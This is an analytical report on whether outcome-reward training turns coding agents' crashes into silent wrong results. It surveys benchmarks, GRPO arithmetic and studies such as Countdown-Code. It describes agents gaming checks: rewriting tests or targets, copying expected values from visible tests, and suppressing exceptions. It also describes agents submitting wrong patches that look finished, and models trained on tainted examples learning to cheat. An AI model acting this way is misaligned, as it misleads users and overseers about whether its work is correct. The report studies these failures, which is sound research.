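# Does outcome-based training turn agents' visible errors into silent failures?

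## Visible failures, silent failures and the checks that tell them apart

A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools, editing files or running code. Developers often train such agents by rewarding results. The agent attempts a task, a procedure checks the result, and training makes the agent's behaviour more likely if the result passed. This training may remove failures, but it may also replace some crashes and error messages with work that looks finished and is wrong. Distinguishing these effects requires first defining when a failure is visible, which depends a good deal on who is looking.

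In *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (December 2025), Evan Sultanik of the security firm Trail of Bits described a small case involving Vendetect, a program he had written to find code copied between two repositories. A developer who suspected that a new open-source tool contained their code ran Vendetect, and it crashed with a stack trace, the list of function calls that Python prints when an error stops a program. The developer asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for help. Claude attributed the crash to a recursive function (one that calls itself) central to the analysis and submitted a pull request, a proposed change to the code, that rewrote the function as a loop. Sultanik reviewed the change and at first found the explanation plausible. The change stopped the crash, but Vendetect's output was now empty, and the unit tests, which each check one piece of the code, failed.

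The function had been working correctly. The developer's repository contained two files whose names differed only in whether the first letter was capitalized, and macOS by default treats such names as the same. Git, the version-control program that Vendetect calls, reported the collision as an error. Vendetect passed on the message but printed a stack trace after it, which made the message easy to miss.

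Vendetect normally shows matching passages side by side with similarity percentages, as Trail of Bits' *Detecting code copying at scale with Vendetect* (2025) explains, and it can send its results to automated licence checks. Someone looking for stolen code could easily read an empty result as "nothing copied", whereas the original crash misled nobody in that way. This is one anecdote, and it gives no evidence that training was the cause. Sultanik attributes Claude's behaviour to missing context, because Claude either did not know or did not trust that the recursion could only go a few levels deep.

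### Rewards and hidden tests

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from instruction to final report. A check is any procedure that accepts or rejects the result of a run, such as a set of tests, a grading program, a second model acting as judge, or a human reviewer. An outcome reward is a training signal that depends only on whether the result passes the check. In the simplest form, it equals 1 if the result passes and 0 if it fails.

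Reinforcement learning uses this number to change the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent attempts the same programming task eight times and three runs pass. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights so that the actions in the three passing runs become slightly more probable and those in the other five slightly less, then repeats this over many other tasks. Because nobody marks which steps mattered, a pointless or harmful step in a passing run becomes more probable along with the good ones.

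The reward therefore depends on the check. If someone had trained an agent on the Vendetect bug and checked only that the program ran on the developer's repository without a stack trace, Claude's change would have earned a 1. It would have earned a 0 if the check had been the project's unit tests.

It also matters whether the agent can see the check. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a written specification and a set of visible tests that the agents could run as often as they liked. A second set stayed hidden and served only to evaluate the finished program. For an SQL database, the visible tests tried joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, and the hidden tests combined them in a single query, as a real user would. The specification already demanded that the features work together, so an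 honest solution should pass both. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

gap = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of hidden tests passed)

Nearly every agent scored close to full marks on the visible tests. The coding agent Claude Code scored about 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones.

*EvilGenie* (2025) uses a simpler split. It removes a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agents. The remaining cases are in a file in the agent's working directory, next to the script that runs them, and the agent can read and edit both.

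### Silent to whom?

A visible failure is one that an observer can see without checking more than usual, such as a crash, an error message, a failed test shown to the user, or a plain statement that the task is not done. A silent failure is a wrong or incomplete result that passes a particular observer's usual checks. Whether a failure is silent can therefore change when the checks change, even if the result stays the same.

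The same failure can be visible to one checker and silent to another. A patch might handle ordinary dates correctly but break on leap years. In training, a grader with a hidden leap-year test rejects the patch and gives it a reward of 0, so the failure is visible. If a customer receives the same patch, tries two dates and moves on, the failure is silent. A training check may also miss a failure that the customer sees, such as a program that crashes within a minute on the customer's real data.

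Some researchers define silent failure relative to a fixed set of checks. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, put each patch from a code-repair agent through four levels. Level 0 checks whether the code parses, and level 1 whether it passes the available functional tests. At level 2 the program Bandit looks for known security flaws, and level 3 roughly scores how exploitable the code looks. A patch that fails level 0 or 1 is an explicit failure, while one that passes both but fails level 2 or 3 is a candidate silent failure, which a person reviews. In one example, an agent had to repair code that built a shell command from outside input. It added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The patch passed the tests because they used only harmless inputs.

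They confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 runs, about one in six. This rate does not generalize well, since all the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old, and the tasks came from collections of security problems. The ladder is more useful. The failures that Bandit flags would have been visible to a team that runs it on every patch, but a team with only functional tests would have merged those patches. Researchers in automated program repair, an older field, call a patch that passes every available test "plausible", which they distinguish from "correct".

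The observer can also be the agent itself, since it depends on what its tools return. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected faults into the tools of six models over 1,920 trials. Three kinds of fault produced an explicit error. The fourth returned a value of the right type with the wrong content, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a corrupted value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without any fault. Compared with that baseline, corrupted values raised the rate by 32 points, about half the 64.5-point increase from explicit errors. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) uses the term "silent API failure" for a tool response that leaves no trace of the failure. An agent that misses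 such a failure may base its whole answer on the faulty response.

This dependence on the observer and their checks makes the effect of training harder to measure. A company that introduces a better test suite in the same month as a newly trained agent may see its silent failures drop even though the agent is no better. A claim of conversion, meaning that tasks which failed visibly before training fail silently after it, requires the same observer to use the same checks in both cases.

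### Hard cases

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a logged failure in a personal-assistant agent in daily use. One component looked for a registry file in three places, found it in none of them, fell back to an unfiltered mode and wrote a line to the log. Nobody read that line for five days. The unit tests passed throughout because the test files were where the programmer had wrongly assumed the real ones would be. Wu counts a failure as silent when an error signal exists somewhere in the system but never reaches a human in a form that allows action. Under the definition used here, the failure was also silent for the agent's owner, but it would have been visible to an operator who read the log every morning. A failure can be silent just because nobody looked, since the wrong result still goes into use even if someone could have found the error. A crash that leaves the user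 with nothing is different, because the user will notice it.

A wrong result can also arrive with an honest caveat. If the agent writes that two of the five input files would not open and that the total leaves them out, the user knows the task is unfinished, and the failure is visible. A stock line advising the user to review the code before relying on it, which accompanies good and bad work alike, changes nothing. In between it gets murky. When a tool result carried a warning, many of the agents in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* mentioned the warning and stated lower confidence, yet by default 70.1% of answers after a warning were wrong. A user who reads the whole reply may well catch such an answer. A program that extracts the number and discards the rest will not. (An agent that claims completion when the files or the database show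 otherwise commits a false success, which is worse than merely leaving out the caveat.)

An agent can also get a correct result by cheating. Suppose the task is to compute one number, and the agent finds the answer file and copies the number from it. This is reward hacking, which means getting the reward by exploiting the check instead of doing the task. Nothing has failed for a user who wanted only the number, but the copied number is also a silent failure if the user wanted a program to run again on next month's data.

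Reward hacking and silent failure overlap but are not the same, and researchers define reward hacking differently. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies reward hacking in models trained on automatically checkable rewards, holds that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not evidence of hacking on its own. Its monitor flags a solution only if the code copies specific values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers that would not generalise. Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap between visible and hidden scores as hacking. The narrower definition seems safer, because Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps in weaker models, which is also what one would expect if those models could not build a program whose parts work together. Their gap is better evidence of failures that an observer with only the visible tests would miss than of any exploit.

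An honest misreading of the task is harder still, because people can disagree about whether anything went wrong. In an example from Trail of Bits, Sultanik asked three leading models of late 2025 to translate a one-line C function, which adds 1 to an integer, into Python, and all three gave the same obvious answer. In C, though, adding 1 to the largest representable integer is undefined behaviour, so the program may wrap around to another value, crash or do something else. Python returns a bigger number. Whether the translation is faulty depends on what the C programmer was relying on, which the code doesn't show. If the programmer needed the wrap-around and the tests never reach it, the failure is silent, even though no one has cheated or concealed anything. The definition of a silent failure doesn't include intent, which is useful because a finished program rarely gives good evidence of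 it.

### Signalled failures, fail-fast and a false friend

Engineers of reliable computers drew similar distinctions decades ago. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) separates faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a bug. An error is the incorrect part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and it is latent until something detects it. A failure occurs when the service users receive is no longer correct. If a mechanism inside the system detects this and warns the user, the failure is signalled; otherwise it is unsignalled. The mechanism can also go wrong, by missing a real failure or raising a false alarm.

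"Unsignalled" is close to "silent" as used here, but it describes whether the system gives a warning, whereas "silent" describes whether the failure gets past an observer's checks. A web page full of garbled text with no warning is unsignalled but not silent, because any reader can see the failure. The taxonomy does consider observers elsewhere, calling a failure inconsistent when users perceive it differently, some perhaps as correct service. It also notes that failures can be "subjective and disputable", since a system may meet its written specification and still be unacceptable to its users, as with the misread task.

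The best-known design rule from this tradition is fail-fast. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, asked that each software module either work correctly or "detect the fault, signal failure and stop operating". Programmers achieve this by having each module routinely check its inputs, intermediate results and outputs. When a module halts, a spare can take over within seconds, and the user sees a short delay. If the module carries on and returns wrong values, nothing triggers the takeover. Pat Helland, in *Fail Fast Is Failing… Fast!*, describes fail-fast as the dominant approach to fault tolerance for over 40 years, but says cloud computing now strains it. Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, asks for a related property in AI-written code, "failure truthfulness", meaning that a program's outputs should accurately reflect whether it succeeded or failed inside. Code that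 suppresses an error by catching and hiding it lacks this property.

"Silent failure" has a different meaning in the older literature. Avižienis and colleagues use it for a failure in which no service arrives at all, such as when a networked machine stops sending messages. They call a system "fail-silent" if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, of that kind. Engineers build such systems on purpose, because a stopped component sends out no wrong data and a neighbour that expects a regular signal from it can detect when it stops. This report uses the term in almost the opposite sense, for an agent that keeps producing faulty output that is accepted. Wu coined "fail-plausible" for an extreme form of this, after a logging bug put a web error page into a stored file that a language model later took as input. The model wrote up the error text as an industry analysis of a "Hugging Face platform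 crisis", and the system delivered it to the user as a routine digest.

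## Conversion and a changed mix of failures

After training, nearly all of an agent's remaining failures may be silent. One explanation is conversion, where tasks that used to crash now end in wrong results. But training may also have removed the crashes and left the old silent failures as they were. Three quantities help to tell these cases apart, and people often confuse them. If an agent attempts 100 tasks and produces c correct results, v visible failures and s silent failures, then:

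silent failures per 100 tasks = s

silent share of all failures = s / (v + s)

chance that a finished-looking result is wrong = s / (c + s)

The number of silent failures measures how much wrong work the observer misses. Their share of all failures can rise even when their number stays the same, because it also depends on the number of visible failures. The chance that a finished-looking result is wrong matters most to someone deciding whether to use one. It leaves out visible failures, because nobody mistakes those for finished work.

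### A worked example

Suppose that, before training, an agent gets 40 of 100 tasks right, fails visibly on 45 and fails silently on 15. Two developers train copies of it in different ways, producing agents A and B. For simplicity, suppose both agents still get the same 40 tasks right and still fail silently on the same 15.

| | Before training | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 75 | 60 |
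| Visible failures | 45 | 10 | 10 |
| Silent failures | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Silent share of all failures | 25% | 60% | 75% |
| Chance that a finished-looking result is wrong | 27% | 17% | 33% |

Agent A now solves 35 of the 45 tasks that used to fail visibly, and the other 10 still fail visibly, so no visible failure has become silent. The silent share of failures rose from 25% to 60% only because total failures fell from 60 to 25. A user now has less reason to distrust a finished result, since 15 out of 90 are wrong, compared with 15 out of 55 before.

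Agent B solves 20 of the 45. Another 15 now fail silently, which makes them cases of conversion. Agent B still solves 20 more tasks than the untrained agent, so a benchmark that counts only correct results would show a clear improvement.

The chance that a finished-looking result is wrong can also mislead, because it can fall even when training converts visible failures into silent ones. An agent with 75 correct results, 5 visible failures and 20 silent ones would have converted 5 tasks under the same assumptions, but this chance would have fallen from 27% to 21%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much effort it takes to find the extra silent failures.

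Without the simplifying assumptions, the totals don't show whether visible failures became silent ones, even for agent B. Training could have fixed 35 of the visible failures and caused 15 silent failures on tasks that the old agent got right, which would be a different problem from conversion. Measuring conversion requires following each task from before training to after it, preferably over several runs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which studies agents that repair bugs spread over several places in the code, notes that the same agent can end differently on identical inputs.

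### Retries, warnings and failure shares

Two recent experiments show how far the quantities can diverge. Neither trains a model, but both change how often the model fails and in what way.

Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write Python programs to fetch the answers to thirty questions about Eurostat data, three times each. With one attempt per run, 46 of the 90 runs were correct, 21 failed visibly and 23 produced a wrong answer without any error. When the model could retry up to twice if its program failed to run or printed malformed output, 69 runs were correct, none failed visibly and 21 failed silently.

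The silent share of failures therefore rose from 52% to 100%. This rise does not establish wholesale conversion, because the number of silent failures fell slightly, and the chance that a finished-looking answer was wrong fell from 33% to 23%. Most of the visible failures were easy to remove, since 15 of the 21 were programs that a safety filter rejected for importing a forbidden module.

Retries converted some visible errors into silent failures. Of the 20 runs that needed a retry, 14 ended correct and 6 ended silently wrong. Those six don't show up in the totals because the two conditions used separate first attempts, and the condition with retries happened to have fewer silent failures among the programs that ran on the first attempt. The retry loop accepted any program that ran and printed valid output, so it could not catch a wrong unit or figure.

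Failures can also move in the opposite direction. In *ArrivalBench*, Kothari (2026) asked models to write data pipelines, which are programs that update a table as new batches of records come in. The models could test their work on a single clean batch. Kothari then reran the finished pipelines with records that arrived late, twice or out of order, as they do in real systems, and compared the final table with one computed from the complete data.

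Under a plain prompt, 9.0% of Claude Sonnet 5's pipelines crashed in these reruns. Among the usable pipelines that had passed the clean test, 48.2% silently produced a wrong table. Adding a paragraph to the prompt that warned about late and duplicate data cut the rate of silent failures to 10.5% but raised the crash rate to 37.0%. When warned, the model mostly protected its tables with primary keys, which prevent two rows from having the same identifier, so a duplicate record stopped the pipeline instead of inflating the revenue.

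The share of pipelines that crashed or were silently wrong fell only from 51.0% to 44.0%. Per 100 pipelines, roughly 49 were correct, 9 crashed and 42 were silently wrong before the warning, compared with 56, 37 and 7 after it. The warning therefore repaired about seven pipelines in a hundred, not the nearly forty that the drop from 48.2% to 10.5% might suggest. Most of the other silent failures became crashes, which is still a gain if a crash is less harmful than a wrong revenue figure, as Kothari argues.

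Published trends often give only shares or omit the number of tasks. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports that the failure rate on a set of chat requests fell from 41.7% with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to under 10% with newer models, while the vast majority of failures remained invisible. Invisible failures per 100 requests must therefore have fallen substantially, so this case is closer to agent A than to agent B.

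*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examines problems that users reported with open models. Incorrect functionality made up 20.8% of the reports for Qwen and 40.1% for Qwen2.5. This increase can't show conversion, because nobody knows how many tasks users ran, and users only report failures they notice.

### *Confident and Wrong*

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) offers some of the most direct evidence that coding agents fail silently. Mehta took 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, and ran each of four models five times on every task. The agent sees the issue and the code but not the tests that decide whether its patch resolves the issue. Mehta recorded how often each agent submitted a patch and how often the patch passed. The other columns below can be calculated from those two rates if a submitted patch counts as a result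 that looks finished.

| Model | Submitted | Resolved | Wrong patches per 100 runs | Wrong patches as a share of all failures | Chance that a submitted patch is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 97% | 65% | 32 | 91% | 33% |
| Gemini | 70% | 50% | 20 | 40% | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 56 | 100% | 56% |
| Llama 4 | 99% | 18% | 81 | 99% | 82% |

Claude resolved the most issues, but a patch from Gemini was slightly less likely to be wrong, because Gemini often submitted nothing. That kind of failure wastes money but doesn't mislead anyone. In all five runs of one matplotlib task, for example, Gemini read files in a loop until it reached the 250-step limit, without editing anything.

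Mehta's own measure, the silent semantic failure rate, is narrower than the share in the table. A task counts only if the agent submits a patch in all five runs and none of the five passes. The rate is the percentage of the agent's failing runs that come from such tasks. GPT-5 had 19 such tasks, so 95 of its 139 failing runs counted, or 68%. Llama 4's rate was 80%.

This is a silent share of failures, so it has the weakness that agent A illustrates. Also, if one run in five happens to succeed, the other four drop out of the count, even though they still fail silently with wrong patches.

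The narrow definition is still useful because it identifies tasks on which an agent often repeats the same mistake. Wrong patches on these tasks resembled each other far more than patches on tasks where the outcome varied. A team that runs an agent five times and trusts the result when the runs agree would therefore accept many of these wrong patches. Using a different model may not help much, since on seven tasks at least three of the four models failed this way. *Beyond Accuracy* describes a similar case where three of four agents produced the same incomplete fix for a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library.

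Submitting does not necessarily show that an agent is confident. Mehta used mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program that lets a model run shell commands. The program's standard prompt, which SWE-bench (2025) published with its GPT-5 results, includes an instruction to submit when the agent has completed its work and "cannot make further progress". A stuck agent has no separate command for giving up. Some submissions may therefore have come with an admission of failure, but they still count toward the submit rate.

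*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls the study a "single-author, limited-sample observational finding", which seems fair. The larger limitation here is that the study compares four different models. GPT-5 submitted more wrong patches than Gemini, but the two differ in far more than their training rewards. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-5 might have crashed on those 19 tasks, or it might have submitted the same wrong patches. The study shows that silent failures occur, but showing that training converts visible errors into silent ones would require comparing one model before and after training.

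Newer models also score higher than the ones Mehta tested. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results of September 2026, which also used mini-SWE-agent but covered all 500 tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 97.0% and GPT-5 solved 69.0%. By this measure, Opus 5 can have produced at most three wrong patches per 100 tasks. Mehta found that GPT-5 solved only 44% of 50 tasks, so rates from those tasks don't describe the whole benchmark.

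The high scores should also be discounted somewhat. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. In 59.4% of them, the reviewers found flaws in the tests or the description that made the task extremely difficult or impossible to solve. Many of the tests rejected correct patches, so some of the silent failures Mehta counted may have been correct patches.

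That percentage comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Any model that scores much above 84% must have passed some of them, and memorization probably helped. OpenAI found that all the frontier models it tested could reproduce fixes or task descriptions they had seen in training. So the drop in wrong patches on this benchmark probably overstates the improvement on new work.

### Honest misreading

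In one of Mehta's cases, both Claude and GPT-5 misread the task. Astropy converted certain arrays to a special type whenever a user added them to a table, and the accepted fix deleted the four lines that did this. Claude treated the task as keeping the current behaviour and adding a warning about a future change, and spent 30 to 50 steps on this in each of five runs. GPT-5 made the same mistake in about 7 steps. Both models submitted a patch in every run, and none passed.

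Mehta also tried giving the agents short prompts before they edited anything. A prompt aimed at their interpretation of the task raised GPT-5's share of resolved runs only from 44.4% to 46.0% and left Claude's at about 65%.

Agents sometimes understand the reported problem but fix the wrong part of the program. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examines 12 tasks that needed only a small patch but no agent had solved. The best agents always found the right file, but in 10 of the 12 tasks they chose the wrong place or scope for the fix, typically patching the code where the symptom appeared and leaving the cause. In one task, a matplotlib figure's resolution doubled each time a program saved and reloaded it. The accepted fix changed three lines in the code that saves the figure, whereas the agent changed the display code in four files. Such patches passed the agents' own tests.

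In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the false beliefs behind such patches. They ran four open-weight models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, and split each model's written reasoning into claims they could check against the code or its documentation. In 127 of the 188 incorrect patches, about two thirds, they traced at least one defect back to a false claim. For example, one agent had stated that the code already handled every e-mail field of a certain kind, when it handled only the first two.

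To test the link, they corrected such a claim just before the agent submitted, then let the agent continue. The agent fixed the linked defect in 89.0% of cases, but only 11.5% of the corrections made the whole task pass, mostly because other defects remained or the tests didn't cover the fixed one.

False claims alone are a poor sign of failure, since 96.7% of the successful runs also contained some. The sample includes only tasks on which all four models submitted a patch, so it can't show how common silent failures are relative to visible ones. In this sample, 57% of the patches submitted by DeepSeek-V3.2 were wrong, compared with 36% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which came out nine months later.

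Wang and colleagues found that the models misread code more often than they misread the task, with 13.5% of claims about the existing code being false, compared with 5.5% of claims about what the task required. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) seems to find the reverse, as missed requirements were the largest source of failure for most combinations of model and tooling, at 24.5% to 46.0% of runs. The two results may be compatible, because an agent that overlooks a requirement makes no false claim about it.

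An agent can also be wrong about whether a task needs any work. Mehta took ten tasks, applied the correct fix in advance, and ran each model five times on each task. The right response was to submit an empty patch, but every model changed the working code in 60% to 90% of its runs. GPT-5 did best, leaving the code alone in 40% of its runs.

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, tested the same idea on 200 tasks with five newer models, which made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Telling the agent to reproduce the bug first, and that it could abstain if the bug was gone, raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of correct abstention from 65.0% to 80.5%. These figures count any edit to executable code, even a harmless one, as an error, so they are not rates of silent failure.

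The opposite mistake, leaving a real bug unfixed, is more serious. Gloaguen and colleagues also gave agents 150 tasks in which an earlier patch had failed to fix the bug. Sonnet 4.6 made no change in 70.7% of them, and in 81.3% when the prompt gave it the option to abstain. The failure is silent if the user takes an empty patch to mean that the bug is gone.

They attribute the needless edits to an "action bias", which they think probably comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that nearly always require a change. Their own results make this doubtful as a full explanation. Under the ordinary prompt, Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone about as often when the bug was still there as when it was gone. GPT-5.4 mini left it alone more often when the bug was still there (77.3%) than when it was gone (60.5%). This looks more like difficulty telling fixed code from broken code than an urge to act.

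## Why an outcome reward could favour silent failure

Many programmers suspect that reinforcement learning teaches agents to hide their failures. Karpathy (2025), a co-founder of OpenAI, complained in a post that language models had become "mortally terrified of exceptions", the errors that stop a program, and blamed whatever AI companies do to them during reinforcement learning. That was an impression, and he offered no measurements. But there is an argument behind the suspicion, with five premises:

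1. Admitting failure earns the agent no more than submitting wrong work.
2. The check accepts some wrong results.
3. The agent sometimes produces such results.
4. Training makes them more frequent.
5. The habit carries over from training to real use.

If all five hold, training will lead the agent to hand in more wrong work that looks finished. The fourth is the hardest to defend.

### No marks for a blank

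*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student taking an exam. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and a blank earn nothing, the student should never leave a blank, since even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. The same holds for any all-or-nothing grader that gives no credit for abstaining, because whatever the student believes about the right answer, some guess has an expected score above zero.

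Kalai and colleagues admit that their proof is trivial, but the argument matters because this kind of grading is common. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including SWE-bench, mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They also asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

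Their argument is mainly about benchmarks, but training rewards often have the same form. Many developers reduce the reward to 0 or 1 to make the check harder to exploit, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

One objection is that the first premise only establishes a tie, because an agent that is certain its patch is wrong gets no reward whether it submits the patch or admits that it's wrong. Unlike a student, a coding agent can also do both. If the check only runs tests on the files, the agent can submit its best patch and write in its final message that the patch probably doesn't work, without lowering its reward.

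Agents are rarely certain that their work will fail, though, and with even a small chance of passing, submitting it earns more reward on average than not submitting. The point about the final message is harder to answer, because the exam argument explains why an agent would submit something but not why it would sound confident. An outcome reward that ignores the message gives the agent no reason either to add a caveat or to leave one out.

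### Weak checks

A false positive is a wrong result that the check accepts. Checks on code clearly produce false positives, though *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such errors, notes that developers often treat the check as exact. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit by Rajan of two public collections of programming tasks, in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Tasks in MBPP, a widely used set of short Python exercises, come with only about three tests each.

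An audit of this kind shows that a wrong solution can pass, but not how often this happens, and the stricter tests used to find wrong solutions may themselves contain mistakes. Zhang examined all 2,821 solutions that earned one model a reward on MBPP's own tests but failed a larger set of tests. About 48% were actually wrong. Some wrong solutions did earn a reward, but counting every disagreement between the two sets of tests as a bug would have overstated their number by about a factor of two.

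The premise is weaker for mathematics, where a program compares the final answer with a known one. *Countdown-Code* treats the reward and the real aim in mathematics as nearly the same. But faulty reasoning can still produce a right answer, which is a false positive if the developer wanted valid reasoning.

### Tricks and ordinary mistakes

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the agent already tries. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a kind of answer that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero. So the third premise matters, and it is often false for tricks that look deliberate.

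*Countdown-Code* gives a model an arithmetic puzzle, in which it must combine some numbers to reach a target, along with a file that tests the answer. The model can solve the puzzle, or it can cheat by changing the target or rewriting the test. Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle.

The result changed when the researchers first trained the models on example solutions. They collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, about 1.2% of which had passed by cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not cheated before, then began to do so during reinforcement learning and eventually cheated in over 96% of its solutions. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the same examples and still hardly cheated. Whether an agent tries a trick thus seems to depend a good deal on the model and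 on the examples it learns from.

Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained to match the patterns of language will make some plausible errors even if its training text contains none. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. For code, Zhang found that before the study's reinforcement learning, models already wrote the same wrong programs that the weak tests later rewarded. In the largest category of these errors, all 55 distinct programs looked like honest attempts.

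### The arithmetic of GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a standard procedure for training on outcome rewards. It first appeared in the DeepSeekMath project, and DeepSeek later used it at a larger scale for its R1 model, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts. The agent attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward of the attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

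A positive advantage makes the actions in an attempt more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task it can't solve. Seven fail, and the eighth passes by a trick, such as returning the answer that the only test expects. The average reward is 1/8 = 0.125 and the standard deviation is √7/8, or about 0.331. The passing attempt's advantage is (1 − 0.125)/0.331, about +2.65, and each failed attempt's advantage is (0 − 0.125)/0.331, about −0.38. Without the trick, all eight rewards would equal the average of 0, so the agent would learn nothing from the task.

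The table gives the values for other numbers of passes. The last column comes from *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026), which proves that the standard deviation also sets the strength of the whole update on a task.

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | Strength of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
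| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0.48 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

A trick therefore gains most on tasks that the agent can't yet solve. It gets +2.65 if it is the only attempt that passes, +1.00 if three honest solutions also pass, and +0.38 if six do. Each honest solution that passes gets the same amount as the trick.

Such tasks don't necessarily dominate training, because the whole update is largest when half the attempts pass. If the agent tries a trick once in a hundred attempts, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts will include it. In the other groups, there is no training signal if the honest attempts all fail. An update that rests on a single success is also noisy, as *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows.

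Part of the effect comes from dividing by the standard deviation, a step some developers leave out. Without it, the lone trick gets an advantage of +0.875, about a third of what it gets with the division, in line with the calculation in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) drops the division because it makes the advantage of a success grow without limit as successes become rarer. But the division also helps an agent learn from a rare honest solution, and *Beyond Variance* (2026) uses it for that purpose.

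### Do the wrong results spread?

Rad and colleagues give a theoretical reason to doubt that they do. Their result depends on one number:

J = (share of right answers the check accepts) − (share of wrong answers the check accepts)

J is the share of right answers a check accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Wrong answers die out during training if J is above zero and take over only if it is below zero. A test suite that accepts 95% of right programs and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.75, so its mistakes slow the learning but don't change the end result. When Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python tasks with artificial errors in the reward, accuracy stopped rising and began to fall as J crossed zero.

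This theory treats all wrong answers to a task as equally likely to pass, but a weak test suite accepts some wrong programs every time and rejects others every time. A wrong program that always passes gets the same reward as a correct one, so GRPO never favours the correct one over it. Rad and colleagues also find that, among answers that pass equally often, the one that was most common at the start eventually displaces the others. A buggy program that always passes could therefore displace the correct solution if it was more common to begin with.

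Zhang tested this with real tests by training two copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO on the same 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps. One copy was rewarded for passing MBPP's original tests, and the other for passing a separate set of about a hundred tests per task. Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

The original tests rewarded wrong code throughout training, and far more often on the tasks that Zhang had flagged beforehand as weakly tested than on the others. But the amount of rewarded wrong code did not grow. It stayed at its starting level, as it did in a second family of models, and it declined in a third. It did not grow in a run with twice as many steps either.

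This looks more like agent A than agent B in the earlier example, because the models improved while their old silent errors remained. It is evidence against the fourth premise for ordinary mistakes, at least for small models on short exercises. Zhang makes no claims about larger models or longer tasks.

In *Countdown-Code*, by contrast, cheating rose from almost nothing to nearly every solution. This is probably because rewriting the test works on every puzzle, so the same behaviour is rewarded repeatedly, while a buggy program for one exercise earns a reward only on that exercise. If so, the fourth premise is much more likely to hold for general tricks than for particular bugs. Suppressing errors could be one such trick, since a program that catches every exception will pass many tests that only check for a crash.

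### From training to use

A habit may also depend on where the agent learned it. An agent that learned to overwrite a test file can't do so for a user who has no tests. Zhang found almost no effect outside the training tasks. On new exercises graded with the stricter tests, the models trained on weak tests scored only 0.20 percentage points below the others, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75 points on the gap.

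The tricks in *Countdown-Code* carried over better. The researchers tested the trained models on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, and used a monitor to check the solutions that passed the visible tests. It flagged 4% of these as cheating for the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and 41% after the model had been trained on the tainted examples and then with reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was 3% after the examples and 17% after reinforcement learning, so the second stage clearly added to the cheating. The models that had seen the examples mostly overwrote the test in the puzzles, but on HumanEval they copied expected values from the visible tests into their code.

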